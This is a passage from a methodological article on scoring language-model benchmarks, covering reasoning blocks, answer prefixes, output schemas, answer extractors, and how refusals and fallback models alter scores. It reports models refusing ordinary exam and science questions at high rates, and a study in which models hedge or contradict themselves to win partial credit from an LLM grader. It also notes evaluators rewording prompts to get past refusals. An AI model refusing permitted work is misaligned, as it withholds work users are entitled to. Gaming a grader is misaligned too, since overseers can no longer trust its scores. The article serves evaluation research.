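To compare the two at similar token counts, the researchers cut normal thinking off at slightly less than the average length of a reply with the dummy block. They then closed the thinking block and added "Final Answer:". At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the dummy block scored 51.3% and the shortened thinking 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking scored higher on a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, normal thinking did better even at low token counts, probably because the dummy block hardly shortened the replies.

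The model can still reason in its reply after the dummy block, so these results don't show that it can do without reasoning. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the model with the dummy block skips a long search but still works through the algebra step by step. Its reply is 373 tokens long, whereas normal thinking took 6,099. The user's message in that example also changed, from a request to think carefully to a request for a direct answer, so the block may not account for all of the reduction. On a small token budget, the model that thinks normally has to answer before it finishes searching.

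### Why a model told to answer directly may still reason

Switching thinking off affects only the thinking block, so a model can still reason in its visible reply. Lei and colleagues switched thinking off in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and still found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions.

The form of the question affects how often the model's replies contain reasoning. For the same questions worded in three ways, 37% of Qwen3-32B's replies contained reasoning when the model had only to confirm or reject a proposed answer, compared with 87% when it had multiple-choice options and 90% when it had neither. Without a proposed answer to check, the model has to work the value out.

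This visible working can account for much of a model's accuracy. With thinking off, the prefix `The answer is \boxed{` lowered four models' average accuracy from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended mathematics, but only from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions.

The same problem affects studies of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. Researchers usually report a gain, which is accuracy with such a prompt minus accuracy in a baseline where the model answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the baseline too.

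They then tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any built-in thinking switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered every question in three conditions:

- **Chain-of-thought:** the prompt included "Let's think step by step."
- **Requested baseline:** the prompt asked for the final answer alone.
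- **Forced baseline:** the prompt was the same as in the requested baseline, but the researchers began the reply with `\boxed{` and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The 16-token limit is needed because a prefix alone doesn't stop a model from putting its working inside the box.

In the requested baseline, 43% of replies on each mathematics test and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A language model that read a sample found a reasoning step in 63% of these long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in at most 1% of the short ones.

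Models gave long replies more often to harder questions. On GSM8K, every reply was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it included "Do not show any working under any circumstances". This is likely because the models learned from many worked solutions, although the study did not test this explanation.

### How the baseline changes which models gain most

Reasoning in the baseline makes the measured gain smaller. Ariel and colleagues estimate by how much with a simple model. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F accuracy in the forced baseline and w the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens. If the long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and the short ones like forced answers, then

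requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

so

C − requested accuracy = (1 − w) × (C − F).

Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max, run with thinking off, fits this well. On 398 MATH-500 questions, it gained 16.0 points from chain-of-thought over the forced baseline but only 2.7 over the requested baseline. It gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain over the requested baseline of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points.

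Because w varies so much between models, the choice of baseline also changes how they rank. The researchers compared every pair of models to see which gained more from chain-of-thought. Changing the baseline reversed the result for 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing only the prompt's layout and wording reversed it for 4% to 8% of pairs.

Near-ties don't explain all the reversals. In 314 pairs on MATH-500, the two models' gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, and 50 of those pairs still changed order. These rankings are by gain, so they don't show that the models' accuracy changed order.

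The formula corrects some of the disagreement. Using it to predict the order under the requested baseline reduced the number of misordered pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It did not help on HotpotQA, where answers are often long names, so a long reply is weak evidence of reasoning. The formula's assumption is only approximate even on MATH-500, where long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time and chain-of-thought answers to the same questions were right 46.9% of the time.

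The baseline can also change a study's conclusion. On MATH-500, larger models gained more from chain-of-thought in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline, but in only four under the forced one. On GSM8K, showing five example questions with answers but no reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning in their replies.

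A forced baseline also has a problem, because starting the reply can do more than remove reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely reasoned in its requested answers, but its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began the reply for it. With this model excluded, the baselines still disagreed on about 18% of pairs in both mathematics tests.

Ariel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the gain with the kind of request people will use, and reporting w. Some hosted models no longer let users turn thinking off, so their published gains depend heavily on how the evaluator obtained the direct answer.

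### Reasoning first, then a prefix

An evaluator who wants both the reasoning and an easily readable answer can get them in two stages:

1. Send the question with thinking on and let the model reason, up to a token limit.
2. Keep the reasoning and the thinking-end marker. If the model reached the limit first, add the marker.
3. Add an answer prefix after the marker, then read the probabilities of the option letters or let the model write a few more tokens.

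*S1Arena-MM* follows this procedure without a worded prefix and reads the probabilities right after the end marker. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of when reasoning models should withhold an answer, uses a written answer marker. It counts the marker only after the thinking block has closed, so a tentative answer in the reasoning isn't mistaken for the final one.

The probabilities in the third step depend on the particular reasoning the model wrote, just as they depend on the prefix. After a thought that supports C, the model may give C a probability close to 1, even if half of its other thoughts would have led to B. An evaluator who wants to measure confidence would need to sample several thoughts per question.

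The first stage takes most of the computation, because generating 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2,000 runs of the model. The second stage adds little if the server has stored its work on the earlier text, but it needs an endpoint that returns the full reasoning and accepts a partly written reply.

### When a token limit spoils the result

If the token limit is too low, the score depends on how briefly a model reasons as well as how accurately. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models with built-in thinking switched on and counted unfinished replies as wrong. On MATH-500, average accuracy was 85.5% with a limit of 30,720 tokens and 51.7% when the same replies were cut off at 3,072. The models scored 53.3% in the requested baseline with thinking off, so at the lower limit thinking would have appeared not to improve accuracy. Even the higher limit cut off 12.8% of the replies.

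The two-stage procedure recovers an answer from unfinished thinking, but the answer may be poor. In the 700-token comparison by Ma and colleagues, the shortened thinking scored 22 points below the dummy block, even though its block was closed and a prefix was added. Qwen3's developers end the thinking less abruptly. When it reaches the limit, they insert a sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and says that the solution must come now. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the model can answer from incomplete reasoning without explicit training for it, but this ability doesn't replace the missing steps.

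A limit on thinking tokens can also hide most of the benefit of thinking in longer tasks. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test in which teams of models must take the right actions on a simulated bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded 20.4% of the time with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking limited to 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no limit.

Removing the token limit isn't always practical. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often never closed the thinking block. Without a limit, they filled the available space with reasoning and scored close to zero. The report uses a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it describes as generous but arbitrary.

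A trial run can give a better basis for choosing the limit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* looked for the smallest limit, up to 2,048 tokens, at which a model finished 90% of its thoughts on 300 practice questions. None of the thinking-mode settings met that target, so the study used 2,048 tokens, even though more than a tenth of the thoughts would probably be incomplete. An evaluator in that position can report how many thoughts the limit cut off for each model. Excluding the questions with unfinished thoughts would probably inflate the model's score, because the hardest questions tend to need the longest reasoning.

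## Getting readable answers when no prefix is allowed

An evaluator can place an answer prefix after a model's reasoning only if the provider accepts a partly written reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, no longer does. Evaluators can instead ask the model for a particular format, have the provider enforce one, or let the model write freely and extract the answer afterwards. Each method loses or misreads different answers, so switching between them can change a score.

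### Which providers accept a prefix

Anthropic's former guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefixes, such as an opening brace to make Claude skip the preamble and write JSON. By October 2025, Anthropic supported prefixes only with extended thinking switched off. Since the Claude 4.6 models, its API has returned an error for any request that ends in a partly written assistant message. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says this is because the models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of a prefix no longer need one.

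The evidence that Mistral accepts prefixes is second-hand. It comes from LiteLLM, a program that gives many providers' models a common interface. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as accepting prefixes. The Anthropic entry is now true only of older models, so the Mistral entry could be out of date too. OpenAI and Google are not on the list, but that doesn't prove their interfaces reject prefixes.

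The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Provider or model | Accepts an answer prefix? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 models and later | No | The request returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Thinking must be off |
| DeepSeek | Yes, as a beta feature | The request goes to a separate beta address |
| Mistral | Yes, according to LiteLLM | The evaluator marks the last message as a prefix |
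| OpenAI and Google | Unconfirmed | A test request would settle it |
| Self-hosted open models | Yes | The template and server must leave the assistant's turn open |

DeepSeek's service also allows a prefix in thinking mode, and according to its *Chat Completions API*, the evaluator can supply the reasoning that comes before the prefix. The API can also return log-probabilities, but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so an unlikely option letter may be missing.

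Other companies that host open models may offer the feature too. On Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek-V3.2 continues a partly written reply if the user turns on `continue_final_message` and turns off `add_generation_prompt`, the same two settings as in Hugging Face's library.

A test request can show whether a service continues the prefix. In LiteLLM's example, the question is who won the 2022 World Cup, the prefix is "Argentina", and the returned text is " won the FIFA World Cup in 2022." If the service had treated the prefix as a finished turn, the reply would probably have started a new sentence. As in this example, the returned text can leave out the prefix, so extraction code may have to add it back.

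### Asking for a format

A format instruction can be sent through any chat endpoint, but the model may not follow it. Anthropic suggests telling Claude in the system prompt to "Respond directly without preamble", then removing any preamble that still appears.

Such instructions fail more often with some models and prompts than with others. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions. They used four prompts and searched each reply for fixed patterns such as "Answer: C". The search found no answer in 5.5% of replies when the prompt contained only the question and options, and in 8.2% when it also asked the model to reason first. An instruction to use a set format cut this to 0.6%.

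Five solved questions, given as earlier turns of the conversation, worked nearly as well. With no format instruction, the patterns missed only 0.8% of replies. This method is still available on Claude, because Anthropic rejects a partly written assistant message only at the end of the conversation. An evaluator can show several exchanges in which the assistant replies "Answer: B" or "Answer: D", then ask the real question.

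Both methods can discourage a model from working through the problem in its reply, which matters most when thinking is off.

### Constraining the answer to a schema

A schema is a machine-readable description of the output that software will accept. This one would suit the glucose question:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "explanation": {"type": "string"},
    "answer": {"type": "string", "enum": ["A", "B", "C", "D"]}
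  },
  "required": ["explanation", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model then has to return a short text and one of four letters. The provider converts the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at each point. In constrained decoding, software usually enforces the grammar by setting the probability of every token it doesn't allow to zero and rescaling the rest, as in first-token scoring. The model therefore produces a letter in the answer field even if it would otherwise have written something else, and the finished JSON doesn't show that this happened.

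A schema guarantees the form of an answer, not that it is correct. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also lists cases in which the form itself can fail:

- Claude can still refuse for safety reasons. The request then counts as successful, but the stop reason is "refusal" and the text may not match the schema.
- A reply that reaches the token limit may be incomplete JSON.
- A value may differ from the schema in its capital letters, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3". This should rarely affect single letters, but a test that compares the full text of the options could mark a correct answer wrong.

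Field order also matters, because the explanation can help the model choose an answer only if it comes first. Claude writes required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema, so making `answer` required and `explanation` optional would put the answer first. Making both fields required keeps the explanation first. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation, because a field that requests step-by-step reasoning can lead to a refusal.

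When a developer turns on a schema, Anthropic also adds a system prompt that describes the expected format, so a difference in score could come from the added prompt or from the restriction on the output. Anthropic's guide doesn't report how a schema affects accuracy, and Molfese and colleagues tested format instructions, not schemas.

An evaluator could separate the effect of requesting JSON from the effect of enforcing it by running the same questions in three conditions: free text, free text with a system message describing the JSON format, and the enforced schema. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the request, and comparing the last two would show roughly what enforcement adds. The thinking setting and token limit would have to be the same in all three. Any loss in accuracy would probably be largest with thinking off and a schema that has only an answer field, because the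 model couldn't write out its reasoning before answering.

Other providers offer similar features with different guarantees. In its guidance for GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to use Structured Outputs where possible instead of describing a schema in the prompt. DeepSeek's JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not particular fields, and the prompt must still ask for JSON. If the model writes something other than JSON, the API replaces the invalid text with spaces. The reply can then look empty even though the stop reason is the normal "stop", and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model produced no answer.

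**Forced tool calls.** Evaluators can also define a tool called `submit_answer`, with the option letter as its only input, and require the model to call it. The answer then has a fixed format because a tool call has to fit a schema. But a forced tool call returns an error on Claude Fable 5.2, just as a prefix does, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also reject forced calls, and DeepSeek rejects them in thinking mode.

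Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts a forced tool call, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* warns that the response then starts with the call and has no thinking block. The evaluator gets a readable answer letter, but the model gives it without reasoning first, as it does when a prefix is placed at the start of the turn.

When a tool call can't be forced, Anthropic recommends naming the tool in the prompt and turning on strict mode. Any call the model makes will then match the schema, but the model can still reply in ordinary text without calling the tool.

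### How a token limit can leave no visible answer

An evaluator who expects a single letter might limit the reply to 16 tokens. That is plenty for a model that answers directly. On current Claude models, however, thinking tokens count towards the same limit:

tokens left for the answer = token limit − tokens used for thinking.

If the limit is 16 tokens and the model uses them all for thinking, the reply ends before any visible text. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and thinking uses 980, the remaining 20 would be enough for an answer letter but probably not for an explanation in JSON. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes a similar result on long tasks, where the response is almost all thinking, followed by a cut-off answer.

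A prompt that worked on one model can fail in this way on its successor. Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, the same instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above (effort is the setting that controls how much the model thinks). Fable 5.2 also has no way to switch thinking off. An evaluator who reuses the old prompt and a small limit could get empty replies and record them as a drop in ability.

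A reply that reaches the token limit has the stop reason "max_tokens", which distinguishes this failure from a refusal. The thinking does not help an evaluator find an answer, because Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 return thinking blocks with no readable text by default and only a summary on request.

Two other changes can affect evaluators who move from older Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* notes that the same text takes about 30% more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6 and earlier, so an old token limit allows less text. Thinking blocks can also come before the answer, in which case code that always reads the first block of a response will miss the answer.

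Anthropic recommends raising the limit or lowering the effort. For an evaluation, raising the limit is safer, because lower effort also reduces the reasoning that the score depends on.

### How far the extractor moves the score

A model can reason in a free-text reply, but the evaluator then has to find the answer in it. Molfese and colleagues compared their search patterns with xFinder, the language model trained to extract answers. The table shows average accuracy for the eight models on MMLU-Redux, with replies of up to 512 tokens.

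| Prompt | Search patterns | xFinder | Replies in which the patterns found no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Request to reason first | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Format instruction | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Five solved examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 0.8% |

The choice of extractor changes the score by up to 2.7 points with free text, but by less than half a point with a fixed format. It also changes how much reasoning appears to help. Reasoning first scored no better than following a format instruction when search patterns extracted the answers, but 2.3 points better when xFinder did.

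The fixed format lowered scores the most on science and mathematics questions, where xFinder gave 47.2% for reasoning first and 43.6% for the format instruction. On humanities questions, xFinder gave 55.0% for both. The search patterns missed more of the reasoned answers, so they made the format instruction look better on humanities questions, with 54.8% against 52.7% for reasoning first.

The share of unread replies gives a quick check on a pattern-based score. If the patterns read every other reply correctly, then

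score from patterns ≤ true score ≤ score from patterns + share of unread replies.

When the prompt asks the model to reason first, the true score would be between 57.6% and 65.8%. If two models' ranges overlap, which one ranks higher may depend on the extractor.

To see which extractor was more accurate, four people labelled the answers in 1,000 replies. Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when two readers always agree. With a format instruction, both methods scored about 0.98 against the human labels. When the reasoning came first, agreement fell to 0.90 for the larger version of xFinder and 0.84 for the patterns, while the people agreed with one another at 0.97. The longer replies were therefore still clear to people, and most of the loss came from the automatic methods.

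### When an extractor supplies the answer itself

Search patterns mostly lower a score, because they miss answers. An extractor model can also raise the score by supplying an answer when the evaluated model didn't give one.

Molfese and colleagues tested this with two sets of 1,000 difficult replies. In the first set, the reasoning supported one option but the reply ended with another. In the second, the reply argued for several options. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. The smaller model marked less than 1% of either set this way.

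The first result depends partly on the marking rule, because the human readers treated a self-contradicting reply as invalid, while another evaluator might reasonably accept its final answer. Accepting one letter from a reply that supports several is harder to defend. Both sets were artificial, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary tests.

In another test, the researchers wrote ambiguous replies that didn't choose any option. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder assigned a letter to between 15% and 59% of them, depending on the wording. Between 68% and 75% of those letters were correct, whereas guessing would give about 25%. The extractor was apparently solving the questions itself, and in a real evaluation the tested model would have received the credit. The smaller xFinder assigned a letter to as many as 97% of the replies, but its letters were right only about as often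 as guesses.

Evaluators can limit this error by counting how often an extractor assigns a letter to replies that people judge to have no answer. They also need to check older prompts that ask for written reasoning, because Claude Haiku 5.5 may decline a request to write its reasoning in the response, particularly inside special tags, and then there is nothing to extract.

### Matching answers without option letters

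Answer matching does not use option letters. The evaluator removes the options, the model writes its own answer, and another language model compares it with a reference answer. On the glucose question, a reply that named the GLUT4 protein could count as correct without mentioning option A.

One risk is that a model could earn marks by hedging. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested this with questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers. Those two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B then acted as matchers. Besides ordinary answers, the researchers requested three kinds of manipulated answer:

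- a longer answer with no added content
- a vague answer that included several possibilities when the model was unsure
- an answer that began with the correct solution, which the researchers supplied, and later contradicted it

The manipulated answers generally scored lower than ordinary ones. When the matcher could only mark answers "correct" or "incorrect", hedging turned a rejected GPQA answer into an accepted one on at most 9.4% of questions for any combination of models and question type. When the matcher could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because any increase in partial credit counted as a success, even a tenth of a point.

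Khatore and colleagues report that ordinary answers scored higher on average than hedged ones in every case except with Gemma-2-2B as the matcher on GPQA. But in their table of effect sizes, Qwen2.5-7B's hedged GPQA answers scored slightly higher than its ordinary ones in seven of eight comparisons with partial credit. This is another reason to prefer grading answers only as correct or incorrect.

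A hedged answer can score lower because it leaves out the specific answer, even if the matcher doesn't detect the hedging. In one physics example, the ordinary answer gave the wavelengths as one-ninth as long, while the hedged version described them only as shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. The contradictory answers are a better test because they were meant to include the correct solution, and they also scored lower than ordinary answers.

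The choice of matcher could matter more than the hedging. Gemma-2-2B gave much higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA and accepted every answer in some groups of questions. An evaluator could detect a matcher this lenient by testing it on a few answers known to be wrong.

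## How refusals and unreadable answers enter the score

In almost every test, some questions end without a usable answer because the model refused, software couldn't read the reply, or the request failed. The evaluator has to decide how to score those questions. When 8% of the answers are missing, a model's score can range from 83% to 90% depending on which of four reasonable rules the evaluator uses.

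### Four rules for a missing answer

Let c be the coverage, the share of questions with a usable answer, and let a be the accuracy on those questions. If the model would have answered a share u of the remaining questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole test would be

T = ca + (1 − c)u.

The evaluator knows c and a but not u, and each scoring rule in effect sets a value for u. The table shows a test with four options per question, where c = 0.92 and a = 0.90. A second model answers the missing questions with accuracy b = 0.80.

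| Rule for missing answers | Value used for u | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0 | ca | 82.8% |
| Guess at random | 1/4 | ca + (1 − c)/4 | 84.8% |
| Let the second model answer | b | ca + (1 − c)b | 89.2% |
| Leave them out | a | a | 90.0% |

Here b is the second model's accuracy on the missing questions, which may differ from its accuracy on the whole test.

*JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs as wrong, so every model has the same denominator and none can raise its score by skipping hard questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, leaves unreadable replies out. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score only from 82.2% to 81.0%. The two rules differ by (1 − c)a, where c is coverage, the share of replies that are readable, and a is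 accuracy on those replies, so the difference is small when coverage is high.

Coverage was much lower on *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate text environments. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the items, and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 40.9%. On the items they answered, they scored almost the same, 36.8% and 36.6%. Counting refusals as wrong gives about 7% and 22%, which makes the newer model look about three times as good.

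Some tests have no right answers, so a refusal can't be marked wrong. *GYROval* (2026), which asks models to choose between two options on questions of cultural values, leaves refusals out. It then replaces each missing reply with the most common answer to that question and repeats the analysis to see whether the results change.

### Bounds on the score for the whole test

The same bounds apply to refusals and failed requests as to unread replies. Since u can't be less than 0 or more than 1,

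ca ≤ T ≤ ca + (1 − c).

In the example, the model's accuracy on the whole test is between 82.8% and 90.8%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits such worst-case bounds to Manski, who proposed them in 1989 for data that researchers observe only selectively. The bounds require no assumptions about why answers are missing, but they don't account for sampling error.

Leaving out the missing answers gives a single figure, but it estimates the score on the whole test only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it didn't answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that this kind of assumption can make a result much less credible, and describes a wide range of weaker assumptions. For example, an evaluator who accepts that the model would do at least as well as guessing on those questions can raise the lower bound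 from 82.8% to 84.8%.

### Why refused questions are not a random sample

Models and filters refuse some subjects far more than others. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared Fable 5 with GPT-5 and two older Claude models. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused to answer 17.4%. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered.

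Most of the refused questions weren't hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and getting 36 wrong. The three other models all answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly. Even if those 215 included all 36 wrong answers, all three models got at least 179 of the 222 refused questions right. Questions from the exam's first step, which covers basic science, made up 92.3% of the refusals but 45.1% of the answered questions.

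Fable 5 would therefore probably have answered many of the refused questions correctly, so 79.7% is a poor estimate of its knowledge. The exact figure is unknown but lies between 79.7% and 97.2%, a range that includes all the other models' scores (94.3% to 96.0%).

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every test once they exclude its refusals. But this compares Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on nearly all the questions. Scoring every model on the same questions would be fairer. The result is better supported on the text version of MedXpertQA, a set of specialist exam questions, where Fable 5 led 57.7% to 54.6% even with its refusals counted as wrong.

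Bounds are of little use when coverage is very low. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 gave usable answers to 6 of 1,122 cases. After the researchers reworded the prompt, it answered 104 of the cases it had refused, and its first diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of those. The other models scored 20.9% to 27.7% on the full test with the original prompt. The researchers warn against concluding that Fable 5 is more accurate, since its 39.4% covers only the cases it did not refuse after the rewording.

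In a test of bias, refusals can themselves be the effect the evaluator is looking for. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. In the first of two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

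Bias audits often drop refusals before scoring, which hides differences in refusal rates between groups. Including the refusals didn't solve the problem for one word-list measure, because it treats a polite refusal as unbiased text. Without refusals, the average bias score for replies about North Koreans was 2.16 times the score for replies about Americans, and including them lowered the ratio to 1.95. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to its bias score.

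Dropping refusals can also distort a comparison between two versions of one model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a 70B Llama model's refusals on MedQA fell from 633 to 50 after training for a warmer tone. The study excluded refusals on that test, so it scored the two versions on somewhat different sets of questions.

### Refusals from outside the model

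In a classifier refusal, a safety filter separate from the model stops the request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that before each prompt reached Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers screened it for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models.

An answer prefix can't undo this kind of refusal. If the filter blocks the prompt, the model never receives it, so there is no reply for the prefix to start. A chat template can't help either, because it only formats the text sent to the model.

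Filters can also stop a reply that the model has already started. In 266 of Fable 5's 305 refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, Okonkwo and colleagues received no text, which suggests that the filter acted on the prompt. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the filter probably acted after the model had begun to reply.

Classifier refusals can be as common as the model's own. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts, and the model refused another 790. About half of the refusals therefore don't show how the model would have replied.

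An evaluator can still change the prompt, and small changes sometimes have a large effect on the refusal rate. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gave Fable 5.1 the same forty digits in two layouts. The model never refused when the digits were written without spaces, but refused 44% of the time when there were spaces between them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, the refusal rate was 89% with the gamble listed first and 1% with the sure option first. The study excluded Opus 5.5 from its analysis because it refused so often.

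Rewording prompts can raise coverage, but the scores remain comparable only if every model gets the new wording. Rewording can also fail, as it did for 90.7% of the cases that Fable 5 had refused on RareBench.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, evaluators had to decide how to handle its refusals. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, automatically answered any prompt that the classifiers flagged. The API returned a refusal for such prompts unless the evaluator had turned on the same fallback.

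Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran Claude Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and the published score of 64.9 blends the two models' answers. The company later listed the model as "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)", so readers can at least see that the score comes from two models.

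A blended score can understate the main model's lead over its fallback. On the questions that Opus 4.8 takes over, the two models' results should be the same apart from chance. The whole lead therefore comes from the other questions:

lead over the fallback model = c(a − b′),

where b′ is the fallback model's accuracy on the questions that the main model answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Fable 5 used the fallback on 9% of tasks and led Opus 4.8 by just over 7 points. On the tasks it answered itself, the lead was probably about 8 points. The formula doesn't apply to comparisons with other companies' models, where the fallback's answers can move the result either way.

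Another testing company, Vals AI, also used the fallback. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), refusals were frequent on biology and cybersecurity questions, and the fallback mainly affected four tests, including the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. The article in The Batch also gives Vals AI's scores with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

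Correct answers from Opus 4.8 make up the difference of almost 38 points on GPQA, so the older model supplied about 40% of the correct answers in a score published as Fable 5's.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores under both rules and the number of tasks that used a fallback, this time either Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. These figures are enough to calculate accuracy with and without the fallback. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and SRE Bench (site reliability engineering).

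| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without fallback (c) | 244 of 267 | 67 of 262 |
| Accuracy on those tasks (a) | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy on tasks with fallback (b) | 69.6% | 16.4% |
| Score with fallback tasks counted as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Blended score | 85.0% | 22.9% |

On SRE Bench, the score could be 10.7%, 22.9% or 41.8%, depending on how refusals are counted. The highest figure covers only a quarter of the tasks, and those tasks may have been easier. Fable 5.1 may have done part of the work before the switch to the older models, so the accuracy with fallback doesn't isolate their performance.

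Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, also reported results for only the tasks that Fable 5 completed without a fallback. Fable 5's pass rate was 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8, according to The Batch. This method excludes the fallback's work, but also about a third of the test. It also depends on good records, since Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch to the fallback in a separate log and not in the reply.

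The refusal rate can also change with the software around the model. The biology software company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 in two agent harnesses, programs that give a model tools and return the results to it. On SpatialBench-Verified, one of LatchBio's biology tests, the refusal rate was 49.3% with the Pi harness and 16.8% with Claude Code. If the model got 60% of the answered tasks right with both harnesses, counting refusals as wrong would give scores of about 30% with Pi and 50% with Claude Code.

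LatchBio doesn't identify the cause. Pi led to more refusals on every test with Fable 5.1, but with Claude Opus 5 it led to fewer on every test outside biosecurity, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for the harness. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. A harness that shows the model different text along the way could plausibly trigger the filter at different points, though LatchBio didn't test this.

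A developer can also change a model's refusal rate by adjusting its filters, without releasing a new model. Anthropic revised the system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's safety testing, after changing how one of the safeguards worked. A score for a filtered model is therefore easier to interpret if the evaluator reports the test date, the harness and the fallback setting.

### How evaluators detect refusals

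The API's stop reason is the simplest evidence of a classifier refusal. An empty reply is weaker evidence because it can have other causes. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, found that the open model Mistral NeMo, which had no moderation system, refused by returning blank text. A reply can also be empty because the model reached its token limit while still thinking.

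Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched the company's Safety Index in December, separates API refusals from model refusals. The distinction matters when comparing models in the index because the company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A refusal by an open model therefore comes from the model itself, whereas a proprietary model's refusal rate can include refusals caused by a classifier.

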